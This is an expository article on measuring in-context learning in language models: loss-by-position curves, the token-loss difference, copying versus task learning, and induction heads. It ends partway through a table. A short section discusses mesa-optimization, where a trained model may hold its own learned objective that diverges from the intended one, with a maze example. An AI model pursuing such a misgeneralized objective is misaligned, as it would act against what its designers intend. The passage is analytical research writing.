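# Measuring in-context adaptation in language models without gradient updates

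## What changes when the weights do not, and the explanations to be told apart

In-context learning is any improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from the text it is processing, while the model's weights stay fixed. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does so. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward. The model's predictions still tend to improve over the course of a document, and a few worked examples at the top of a prompt can be enough to get it to translate, sort reviews or add numbers. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what causes it. Proposed explanations range from simple repetition of something earlier in the text to a small learning algorithm that runs inside the model.

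### The working parts

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The context is the sequence of tokens the model can use when it predicts the next one. In most of the paper's experiments, the context held 1,024 tokens.

Most of the models in this research are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head scores the positions up to that point and turns the scores into proportions. It then mixes information from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the model's representation of the current position. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 96 layers with 96 heads in each,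 or 9,216 heads.

Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicted the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token. Because losses are logarithms, a difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. If the average loss drops by 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens grows by a factor of about 1.5.

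Training lowers this loss by gradient updates. For each weight w, the training program works out how the average loss L on a batch of text would change if w moved slightly, and then moves w a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 such updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

A trained model's weights stay fixed when it processes a prompt. Its activations, the intermediate values it computes to make a prediction, differ between prompts because they depend on everything in the context. Whatever the model picked up from one context is lost when a new one starts.

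### General prediction and named tasks

Two conceptions of in-context learning have been in use since 2020, and they lead to different measurements. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces one to Kaplan and colleagues and the other to Brown and colleagues.

Kaplan and colleagues' conception of in-context adaptation concerns prediction in general. They plotted the loss at each position in the context and found that it falls roughly as a power law, with smaller and smaller gains further into the text. Olsson and colleagues summarised this as one number, the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. This measure doesn't require choosing a task, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

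Another difficulty is that text itself becomes more predictable the more of it one has seen. The entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, Hₙ, is the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Extra context cannot make a perfect predictor worse, so Hₙ never rises as n grows, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that it declines as a power law. A real model's loss is Hₙ plus a penalty for the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. We should therefore expect the loss of any decent predictor that uses its context to fall as n grows, however it uses that context. Kaplan and colleagues were unsure whether their power law reflected correlations in language or something more general about the architecture and its training.

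In Brown and colleagues' few-shot tests, the prompt holds solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new query, and the weights do not change. The usual measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new queries that the model gets right. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The examples more plausibly showed the model what kind of answer was wanted than taught it trivia. They answer different questions from the ones in the test, and the model had no documents to consult, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

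Brown and colleagues defined their terms to leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognizes one from training, and they described a spectrum between the two. They thought translation must come from training, while unscrambling words and using made-up words looked more like things a model might learn on the spot. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that their definition does not require a new task, although practitioners often use the term as if it did.

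Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) widen the term further in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They propose that any sequence task elicits a kind of in-context learning if the context non-trivially lowers the loss, meaning that the best predictor with access to the whole history beats the best predictor with only the current observation and its position. Few-shot learning is then a narrow case, alongside following instructions, continuing a time series, and working out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Even storing one item and reproducing it later would count, and they point out that a model trained to do this can do it with items absent from its training. *Nested Learning* (2025) also uses the most general definition, which does not depend on the model being a transformer.

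The broad usage is more convenient for measurement because it describes an effect without specifying its cause. The word "learning" here does not imply any particular mechanism.

### One prompt, four explanations

Take a prompt that lists words, each followed by a label, and ends with a word whose label the model has to supply.

Suppose a prompt reads "harbour 7, velvet 2, candle 5, velvet". The model can get the answer, 2, by copying, which means retrieving a continuation that appeared earlier in the context. Olsson and colleagues studied attention heads that do this, which they call induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. This rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it works on pairings that never appeared in training.

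Now make the labels familiar: "delightful positive, dreadful negative, cheerful positive, gloomy". "Gloomy" has not occurred before, so literal copying has nothing to retrieve. But the training data are full of text that sorts language into positive and negative, and the model only has to identify that this is what the prompt is about. This is task recognition, or retrieval from the weights. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave it a definition sharp enough to test. For example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, a model that relies on recognition alone satisfies

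p(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. If the prompt labels "delightful" as negative and "dreadful" as positive, such a model will still answer "negative" for "gloomy".

This is narrower than the everyday idea of recognizing a task. A model's training data might also have included reversed labels, for instance in word games about opposites, and the model would then need the pairing to identify which of the two known tasks applied. Because that is still retrieval from the weights, sensitivity to the pairing is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

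Finally, task learning means inferring from the context an input-output rule that training did not supply. Suppose anything that is edible or can fly gets K, and everything else gets Q. The prompt might be: "bread K, wasp K, nail Q, bottle Q, helicopter". The correct answer is K. The notions of food and flight come from training, but presumably this combination of them and its labels do not. The four pairs also fit the rule "comes from a living thing", which would make the helicopter a Q. A fifth pair, "ivy Q", rules out that alternative, so further examples should keep helping a model that is really inferring the rule.

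Pan and colleagues concede that a large model that appears to learn a task may be mapping the patterns in its examples back onto concepts from training, and that this could be called an advanced form of task recognition. Still, task learning and task recognition seem to differ. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities over the course of training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context performance. A model may also encode a new rule in its activations without using it in its answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) report that open-weight models struggled to use new meanings defined in the context even when their internal representations encoded them. The best closed reasoning models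 in the study could not reliably exploit novel patterns either.

Optimization-like adaptation is a narrower case of task learning, in which the language model fits an internal model to the context by reducing the internal model's error on it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesizes that, as tokens arrive, the transformer builds a small sequence-specific model with parameters Φ and improves Φ by gradient steps on an objective it computes from the tokens so far.

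The helicopter prompt shows what that would involve. Let the internal model describe each word by two features, e (1 if the thing is edible, otherwise 0) and f (1 if it flies, otherwise 0), and give it the score

s = a·e + b·f + c

where a positive score means K. Code K as +1 and Q as −1, start with a = b = c = 0, and take as the error half the sum of the squared differences between label and score. A gradient step of size 0.5 then raises a to 0.5, because bread is edible and has the label +1. It raises b to 0.5 on account of the wasp. The two Ks and two Qs cancel, so c stays at zero. The helicopter flies, its score is 0.5, and the answer is K. In a transformer the numbers a, b and c would be activations. The weights would encode the fitting procedure and would not move.

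But a model can reach the same answer without fitting anything. A head that looks for the most similar earlier word and copies its label will also produce K. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models do this kind of fuzzy matching. The two procedures can even coincide exactly. After one gradient step from zero, the score of a new word is the sum of the earlier labels, each weighted by how much its word overlaps with the new one (counting the constant c as a feature that all words share), times the step size. Attention naturally computes this kind of similarity-weighted sum, which helps explain how *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* could construct a gradient step out of a single simplified attention layer. The procedures differ only with further steps, when the fitting corrects the errors that remain.

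### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can try to pull the explanations apart by changing the labels, choosing a task the model has not met, or adding examples.

| Explanation | Labels changed | Task new to the model | More examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Answer follows the changed label if the queried word appeared earlier; otherwise no help | Right only on repeats and near-repeats | Help only by making a match more likely |
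| Task recognition | Shuffling familiar labels does little harm; meaningless labels leave it near chance | Fails, or applies the nearest known task | Gains level off once the task is clear |
| Task learning | Answer follows the new labels, even meaningless ones; random labels do harm | Succeeds, given enough examples | Gains continue while the rule is still uncertain |
| Optimization-like adaptation | As for task learning | As for task learning | As for task learning, with errors shrinking in the pattern of a specific fitting procedure |

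Pan and colleagues note that recognition and learning operate together in ordinary prompts, where the examples carry their correct labels, so a high score on such a prompt gives little evidence about either.

The column on new tasks would give the clearest evidence, but it is the hardest to fill. Brown and colleagues had to build tools to look for test questions in GPT-3's training data, and a task is harder to search for than a question because it can appear in many formats.

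The bottom two rows are nearly identical, which matters most when asking whether the model learns by optimization. Scoring its answers on altered prompts as right or wrong can distinguish learning from recognition, but can hardly show that the model learns by reducing an error. To show that, a researcher needs either to find a close numerical match between the model's predictions and those of a known algorithm, or to examine the model's internal computation.

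### Why alignment researchers asked

Part of the interest in optimization-like adaptation comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans or other candidates for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through weights. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with its own objective.

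That second objective is whatever happened to produce good performance during training, not something anyone wrote, and in other settings it may call for different behavior than the intended objective. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it could navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

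Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Similarly, neither low loss nor high few-shot accuracy can establish that a model is a mesa-optimizer.

In 2019 the nearest thing to an example of hidden optimization was research on meta-learning, in which networks trained on many varied tasks adapt to a new one without retraining. Language models later turned out to do something similar, and Olsson and colleagues called in-context learning an obvious way for hidden optimization to arise in future, whether or not it does so today. They saw no sign of mesa-optimizers, however, and the primary mechanism they found, at least in small models, was the induction head. They also worried that if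 a long context can change what a model does, its behaviour after such a context is hard to anticipate. That worry does not depend on optimization, and it applies even when the context only calls up something the model could already do.

Later work has applied the term "mesa-optimization" to something much smaller. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, it means fitting an internal model to a sequence. In the helicopter example, the objective is the error on four labels, the search runs over three numbers, and the output is a prediction. Nothing in this process represents a preferred state of the world or chooses actions to bring one about.

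Whether such a process meets the 2019 definition is debatable. The definition is loose about what the search may range over, which is a reason to include it. But a circuit can compute the gradient step for squared error without representing squared error anywhere as an objective, and nobody could give that circuit a different objective without rebuilding it. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, so the definition alone probably won't settle the question.

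For safety, the difference between fitting a model to the context and pursuing a goal in the world matters more than the word used. Evidence of goal pursuit would have to show that the system keeps an objective from one context to another and selects actions for their expected effect on that objective. A model could do this without any gradient steps in its activations. It could also run gradient descent on every prompt and have no goal beyond predicting the next token, so evidence that a model fits its context is not evidence that it pursues a goal.

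## Loss at successive positions in ordinary text

To draw a loss-by-position curve, a researcher needs many passages of equal length that the model did not see in training. The model processes each passage once. Because a transformer makes a prediction at every position, a passage of 1,024 tokens gives 1,024 losses. The researcher then averages over the passages, one position at a time:

L(T) = −(1/M) · Σ ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

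Here M is the number of passages, the sum runs over all of them, and x_T is the token at position T. Averaging is needed because individual losses vary widely. The loss is almost zero on the last word of a familiar phrase but can reach ten nats on a surname that appears for the first time.

### The shape of the curve

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in token position T, L(T) = A·T^(−α), where A is the loss on the first token and α sets how fast the loss falls. With the illustrative values A = 4 and α = 0.07, the loss is 3.04 nats at token 50 and 2.59 at token 500. One extra token of context lowers the loss by about 0.0043 nats at token 50 and 0.00036 at token 500, nearly twelve times less. The loss keeps falling, but on a linear axis the curve looks flat after its steep initial drop, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using new context.

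The same curve is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of position. Its slope is dL/d(ln T) = −αL, which is −0.21 at token 50 and −0.18 at token 500. Going from 50 tokens to 100 lowers the loss by 0.14 nats, and going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by 0.12. Researchers usually take the slope against the logarithm because it measures the gain from a given percentage increase in context, and that gain changes slowly.

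Loss can't follow a pure power law indefinitely, because it would approach zero in a long enough text, and some of what people write is unpredictable however much one has read. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law plus a constant for language. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fitted a hyperbola that levels off, using models with tens of millions of weights or fewer. The choice of formula matters mainly when extrapolating to much longer contexts.

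Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the text forward, did as well as transformers on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones. Among transformers, the curves for larger models had larger exponents, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models recognize patterns from less context. During training, a model learned short-range information before longer-range correlations.

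They found that even modestly sized models trained on contexts of just eight tokens beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very earliest tokens, because the short-context models could devote all their capacity to those positions. The loss near the start of a text therefore depends partly on how training divided the model's capacity across positions, so it is not a neutral baseline. Any measure that subtracts a later loss from an earlier one is affected by the same division.

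### Two points on the curve

Olsson and colleagues reduced the curve to two of its points. Their "in-context learning score" is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a model that improves gets a negative number. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the subtraction the other way round and speak of 0.4 nats of in-context learning.) The token-loss difference reverses the published sign:

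D = L(50) − L(500)

A higher D means more improvement. Olsson and colleagues call the two positions somewhat arbitrary but give reasons for choosing them. The 50th token is still near the start, but by then a model has had the chance to identify basic properties of the text, such as its language and document type. The 500th is close to the end of a 512-token context.

Consider some made-up models:

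| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A, made worse at token 50 only | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Models A and B have the same score, although B predicts better everywhere. B even does better at token 50 than A does at token 500. The third model is model A with damage that affects only the earlier position. It has the highest score in the table, although it doesn't predict better than A anywhere.

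Results like the third row occur in practice. When Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in small models without the usual feed-forward layers, disabling most of the heads other than induction heads raised the score. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so damaging its use of general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. Showing that a model has become better at using context therefore requires looking at both losses, not only at a rise in D.

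The comparison also depends on the choice to subtract losses. Loss falls by 0.4 for both A and B, but B starts lower, so its proportional drop is larger. If the losses each follow a power law between the two positions, the exponent is ln(3.0/2.6)/ln 10 ≈ 0.062 for A and ln(2.4/2.0)/ln 10 ≈ 0.079 for B, so B adapts faster by that measure. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models have larger exponents is therefore consistent with a token-loss difference that stays the same as models grow.

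### The same 0.4 nats at every size

The token-loss difference is nearly the same across model sizes. Olsson and colleagues measured it in small models of up to six layers and in a series of full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. After rising suddenly early in training, it was about 0.4 nats in all of them except the single-layer models, where it never rose much.

Olsson and colleagues checked whether the similar improvement across models came from the choice of positions. They fixed the late position at token 8,192, the last in the context window, and varied the early one. The amount of improvement still differed only slightly between models. With some early positions, the small models improved slightly more, because their loss falls a little faster around token 100. Olsson and colleagues interpret this as small models making easy gains that the large ones had already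 made.

Large models still predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, the loss curves run roughly parallel, so a measure that starts at token 50 misses the positions where most of the gap develops.

To explain why the remaining gain is constant across model sizes, Olsson and colleagues suggest that a large model has more knowledge of the world and so has less to learn from the text. They also argue that its 0.4 nats are harder to achieve. A poor predictor can lower its loss by using simple regularities, but a good one already uses those and needs subtler ones to gain the same amount. They can't explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should balance so exactly. They add that there may be little overlap between what a model can learn from context and what it can learn in other ways, in which case the remaining gains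 don't get harder at all.

There is a duller possibility, which is that the constant belongs to the text. Since a model's loss is the entropy of the next token plus a penalty for the model's own errors, the token-loss difference is

D = [H(50) − H(500)] + [penalty(50) − penalty(500)]

where H(T) is the entropy at position T. If a model's penalty is about equal at the two positions, the second bracket vanishes and D is simply the amount by which the text becomes more predictable. Every such model would get the same score on the same kind of text. The one-layer models show that the penalty isn't always so even. Testing the idea directly would require knowing the entropy of natural language, and Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of that from the largest language models of 2020.

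### Different positions hold different text

The tokens at positions 50 and 500 may differ in ways unrelated to how much text precedes them.

If every passage begins at the start of a document, the early positions contain titles, bylines, dates and legal notices, while the later ones contain running prose. This could bias a comparison of early and late loss in either direction, because names in a byline are hard to predict and a standard copyright notice is easy. Averaging over more passages won't remove the bias because it is the same in all of them. Short documents add another bias because they contribute to the average loss at early positions but not at later ones.

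A common way to avoid partly empty passages is to pack documents end to end and cut the stream into equal windows. This spreads document openings across positions, but it also resets the topic wherever one document ends and the next begins. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used has 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1,130 tokens per document. If packed documents were all that length, roughly two windows in five would have a boundary between token 50 and token 500. A token just after such a boundary has hundreds of tokens before it, but almost none of them are relevant. Packing therefore tends to make a model look worse at using context than it is.

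In images, the content of a position can strongly affect the loss there. When a model generates a picture row by row, position 50 is always the same place in the picture. Henighan and colleagues found that the power law plus a constant described loss against position well for language and video, but not for images.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* makes explicit the assumption behind the token-loss difference, which is that the process generating the text is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere. The paper's theory starts from the change in loss on a single token when the model sees n previous tokens instead of n − 1, and it needs stationarity to derive differences between positions. Under that assumption, the token-loss difference between positions 450 tokens apart is the sum of 450 such one-token gains. Without it, the difference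 mixes the benefit of context with the effects of whatever else distinguishes the two positions.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. When an LSTM and a transformer are tested on the same passages, the openings and boundaries are the same for both, so they cannot explain why the LSTM falls behind on later tokens.

### Keeping the target fixed

A better design scores the same token twice, once with a long context and once with a short one:

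gain = ln p(token | long context) − ln p(token | short context)

Scoring the same token with a shorter and a longer context keeps the token fixed, for example a rare surname, and changes only the context. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, call the change in the token's log probability the log probability gain. A gain of 2 nats means that the longer context multiplied the token's probability by about 7.4.

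*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured how an LSTM's loss on target words changed when it was given only the most recent n tokens. Removing text more than about 150 tokens back in news articles, or 250 in Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1%. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so this is an increase of about 0.01 nats. The amount of context the model used varied widely between words. It relied on the last 10 tokens for determiners such as "the" but needed more than 200 for infrequent words.

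How much current transformers benefit from distant text depends on what one counts as a benefit. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model still ranks the correct token first, by a margin of at least 0.2 in probability. The study used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and hid earlier text by blocking attention to it, which left every token at its original position. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents thousands of tokens long. However, this figure covers only tokens that the models predicted correctly, which excludes many hard ones. The models needed more text when the whole probability distribution had to stay close to the full-context one.

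*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) repeatedly doubled the context, starting from 2,000 tokens, and counted any improvement, however small. In almost every setting, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and a smaller share became harder. Fang and colleagues used a much higher threshold and found that, in a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from long context.

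These results are consistent with each other if distant text helps many tokens slightly and a few a lot. Average loss can't be used to separate these effects, because it falls by 0.1 nats whether the loss drops by 2 nats on one token in twenty or by 0.1 nats on every token.

Only the loss on the few tokens with large gains seems to track performance on long documents. LongPPL, a measure from Fang and colleagues, is the tested model's perplexity on such tokens alone. A strong model first selects the tokens whose log-probability rises by more than 2 nats when it can see text beyond the last 4,096 tokens, and whose probability is then at least about 14%. Fang and colleagues compared LongPPL with ordinary perplexity as a predictor of scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a good predictor should have a correlation close to −1 with the scores.

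| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench (mainly realistic tasks, such as questions about several documents) | −0.11 | −0.97 |
| LongEval (retrieving a value from a long list) | 0.31 | −0.85 |
| RULER (synthetic tasks, such as finding a planted fact) | 0.33 | −0.83 |

The improvement is striking, but LongPPL does not measure how much a model adapts. It uses the gain to choose tokens, then reports how well the model predicts them with the full context. Two of the three benchmarks largely test whether a model can find something in the text and repeat it. Other work had already criticized the use of averages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three groups who found that perplexity on long texts did not track comprehension of them. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suspect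 that giving every token equal weight in training also holds models back.

### What the distant text contributes

Truncating the context shows that earlier text helps. Shuffling or replacing that text, while keeping the target fixed, gives some idea of what makes it useful. In the LSTM that Khandelwal and colleagues studied, shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back did not affect the loss, but replacing them with random words raised it. The model seemed to retain roughly which of those words had appeared, but not their order.

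Such tests have a flaw. A model that has only ever read normal prose may stumble over scrambled prose because it looks strange, even if the scrambling removed nothing useful. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, got around this by training a new transformer on each kind of altered context. They then calculated what share of the benefit of the extra context the alteration had destroyed:

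share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss with short context − loss with full context)

If 512 extra tokens of context lower the loss from 3.00 to 2.96, but only to 2.97 when their words are shuffled, then shuffling removes a quarter of the benefit.

On Wikipedia text, shuffling all the words in a stretch of context removed 41% of its benefit for predicting targets up to 256 tokens after it, and shuffling whole sentences removed 17%. Deleting everything except the nouns removed less than 15%. Replacing the stretch with earlier text from the same article, which would usually be on a similar topic, removed 55%. So the benefit can't come only from the general topic, and much of it comes from the particular nouns in the nearby text.

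For targets further away, shuffling all the words was much more harmful, at 84%, but keeping only the nouns improved prediction. Olsson and colleagues advise caution about the noun result because the differences in loss are small and retrained models vary between runs. The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may benefit more from word order.

Some of the benefit of earlier text seems to come from copying. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that altering text more than 2,000 tokens back barely changed a transformer's overall perplexity. But when a target token had last appeared that far back, deleting its earlier appearances made it harder to predict. By contrast, for words that had occurred only more than 50 tokens earlier, the LSTM's predictions suffered more from losing the rest of the distant text than from losing the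 word itself.

A gain on a fixed target shows that the model uses its context. A loss that falls with position is good but somewhat weaker evidence of this, because the text being predicted also changes. Neither result shows how the model uses the context, since copying, task recognition and task learning would all lower the loss on later tokens. A steep curve doesn't favour task learning either, because retrieval can produce the steeper curve in small models trained on artificial tasks. Ordinary prose seldom requires a reader to work out a rule that no earlier text has followed, so a model could be very good at task learning with hardly any effect on its average loss.

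## Induction heads and the case for tying the score to them

Olsson and colleagues looked inside transformers for the parts that produce the fall in loss, and argued that induction heads might account for most of it in models of any size. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and it is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

### The two-step circuit

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head makes "Dursley" a likely next token, with the help of another head in an earlier layer. (Real models often split such a name into several tokens, but here it counts as one.)

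The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the representation at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position where "Mrs" is recorded as the preceding token. That position holds "Dursley", and the head raises that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The match doesn't depend on what the attended token is, so the rule works for any pair of tokens.

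A one-layer transformer can't do this because a head's attention depends on comparing the contents of two positions, and without an earlier head, nothing at "Dursley" records the word before it. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head attends to the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after that.

Real heads follow the recipe only approximately. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by disabling the head. For the induction head, a simple approximation based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on pairs of tokens recovered another 10%. In the post *causal scrubbing results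 on induction heads*, a similar two-step hypothesis explained only 35% of the loss in a small model, while a more general one that allowed information to arrive by more routes explained 89%.

### Scoring a head

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of s random tokens, followed by the same sequence without its last token. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the current token the first time. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that it gives to that position. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as

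score = (1/(s − 1)) · Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i = 1, …, s − 1

where A(q, k) is the share of the head's attention that goes from position q to position k.

In the sequence "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven", s = 4. The second "lamp", at position 5, should attend to "river" at position 2, and positions 6 and 7 should attend to positions 3 and 4. If a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on these targets, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far puts 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 on them, for a score of 0.17. This baseline is much lower for longer sequences. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a baseline of about 0.011, while the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

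The tokens are random so that a head can't reach the right position by attending to an earlier word that would plausibly come next, as it could in ordinary prose.

Induction requires a head to attend to the right token and then copy it, so Olsson and colleagues scored copying separately. They measured how much of the head's direct increase to the logits went to the token it was attending to, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some heads in their larger models matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they found the repeated continuation but did not promote it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found that a score based on attention alone was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction.

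Neither score measures how much a head helps the model. In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the top-scoring head significantly reduced performance on a synthetic copying task in three models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Across the eight models, the correlation between the top score and the gain from context was positive but not significant (0.57, p = 0.139). This is weak evidence against a relationship, because one could easily go undetected in eight models with such similar scores. The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence that a head can score high without contributing much, and it shows why *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses ablations to test the importance of high-scoring heads.

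### Watching the heads form

Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of 34 transformers at successive points in training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, and in the same window the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. They place this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although the details they give for the small models put it at about 1 to 3 billion. The training loss also has a visible bump during this window. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

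The predictions that changed were the ones copying should affect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying makes predictions worse whenever a text departs from its earlier pattern, and it improves average loss only because repetition is more common.

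The two changes occur together in so many models that they are probably related, but one need not cause the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might be learning at this point to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms that use context possible. For large models, even the timing is uncertain. Each of the six full-scale models had only 14 or 15 saved copies, at intervals that doubled. The four smaller ones had copies at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls inside the window.

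The token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats after the transition, but the mechanism behind it could still change. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the transition than for fully trained models.

### Changing when the heads can form

To go beyond correlation, they altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. In the altered models, which have what the paper calls smeared keys, each position's key is a mixture of its own and its predecessor's:

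new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. If it is 0.5, half of the key at "Dursley" comes from "Mrs", and a single head can find the match without help from an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys formed induction heads and showed the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that these results add to the evidence from ablation, because disabling a head in a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

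The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the gain depends on learning to combine layers, since these models have only one. But smeared keys give every head access to the preceding token, so they might help mechanisms other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, and leave open whether bigger models have other mechanisms.

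Şahin and colleagues did the opposite and reduced the incentive to copy. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters but ignored its loss on any token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and the sudden rise in the token-loss difference disappeared. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying.

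This strengthens the link between induction heads and the score but also makes the link less impressive. If nearly a third of tokens are predictable by copying, a measure of average loss will change a lot when a model learns to copy. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the token-loss difference using only cases where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying, even the ordinary model showed no sudden rise.

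### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from ablating heads in small models. They ran a model on a text and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to attend where they had before. This isolates what a head contributes to the output, but it leaves out a previous-token head's role in guiding an induction head to the right place.

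In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because the logits are close to a sum of contributions from individual heads, plus a term that depends only on the current token and so can't use context. Feed-forward layers make ablation harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt a later layer that never needed the head's information, or do little harm because a similar head still supplies that information.

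Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute to test. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports later ablations on models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference than for few-shot accuracy.

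Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the grades were:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
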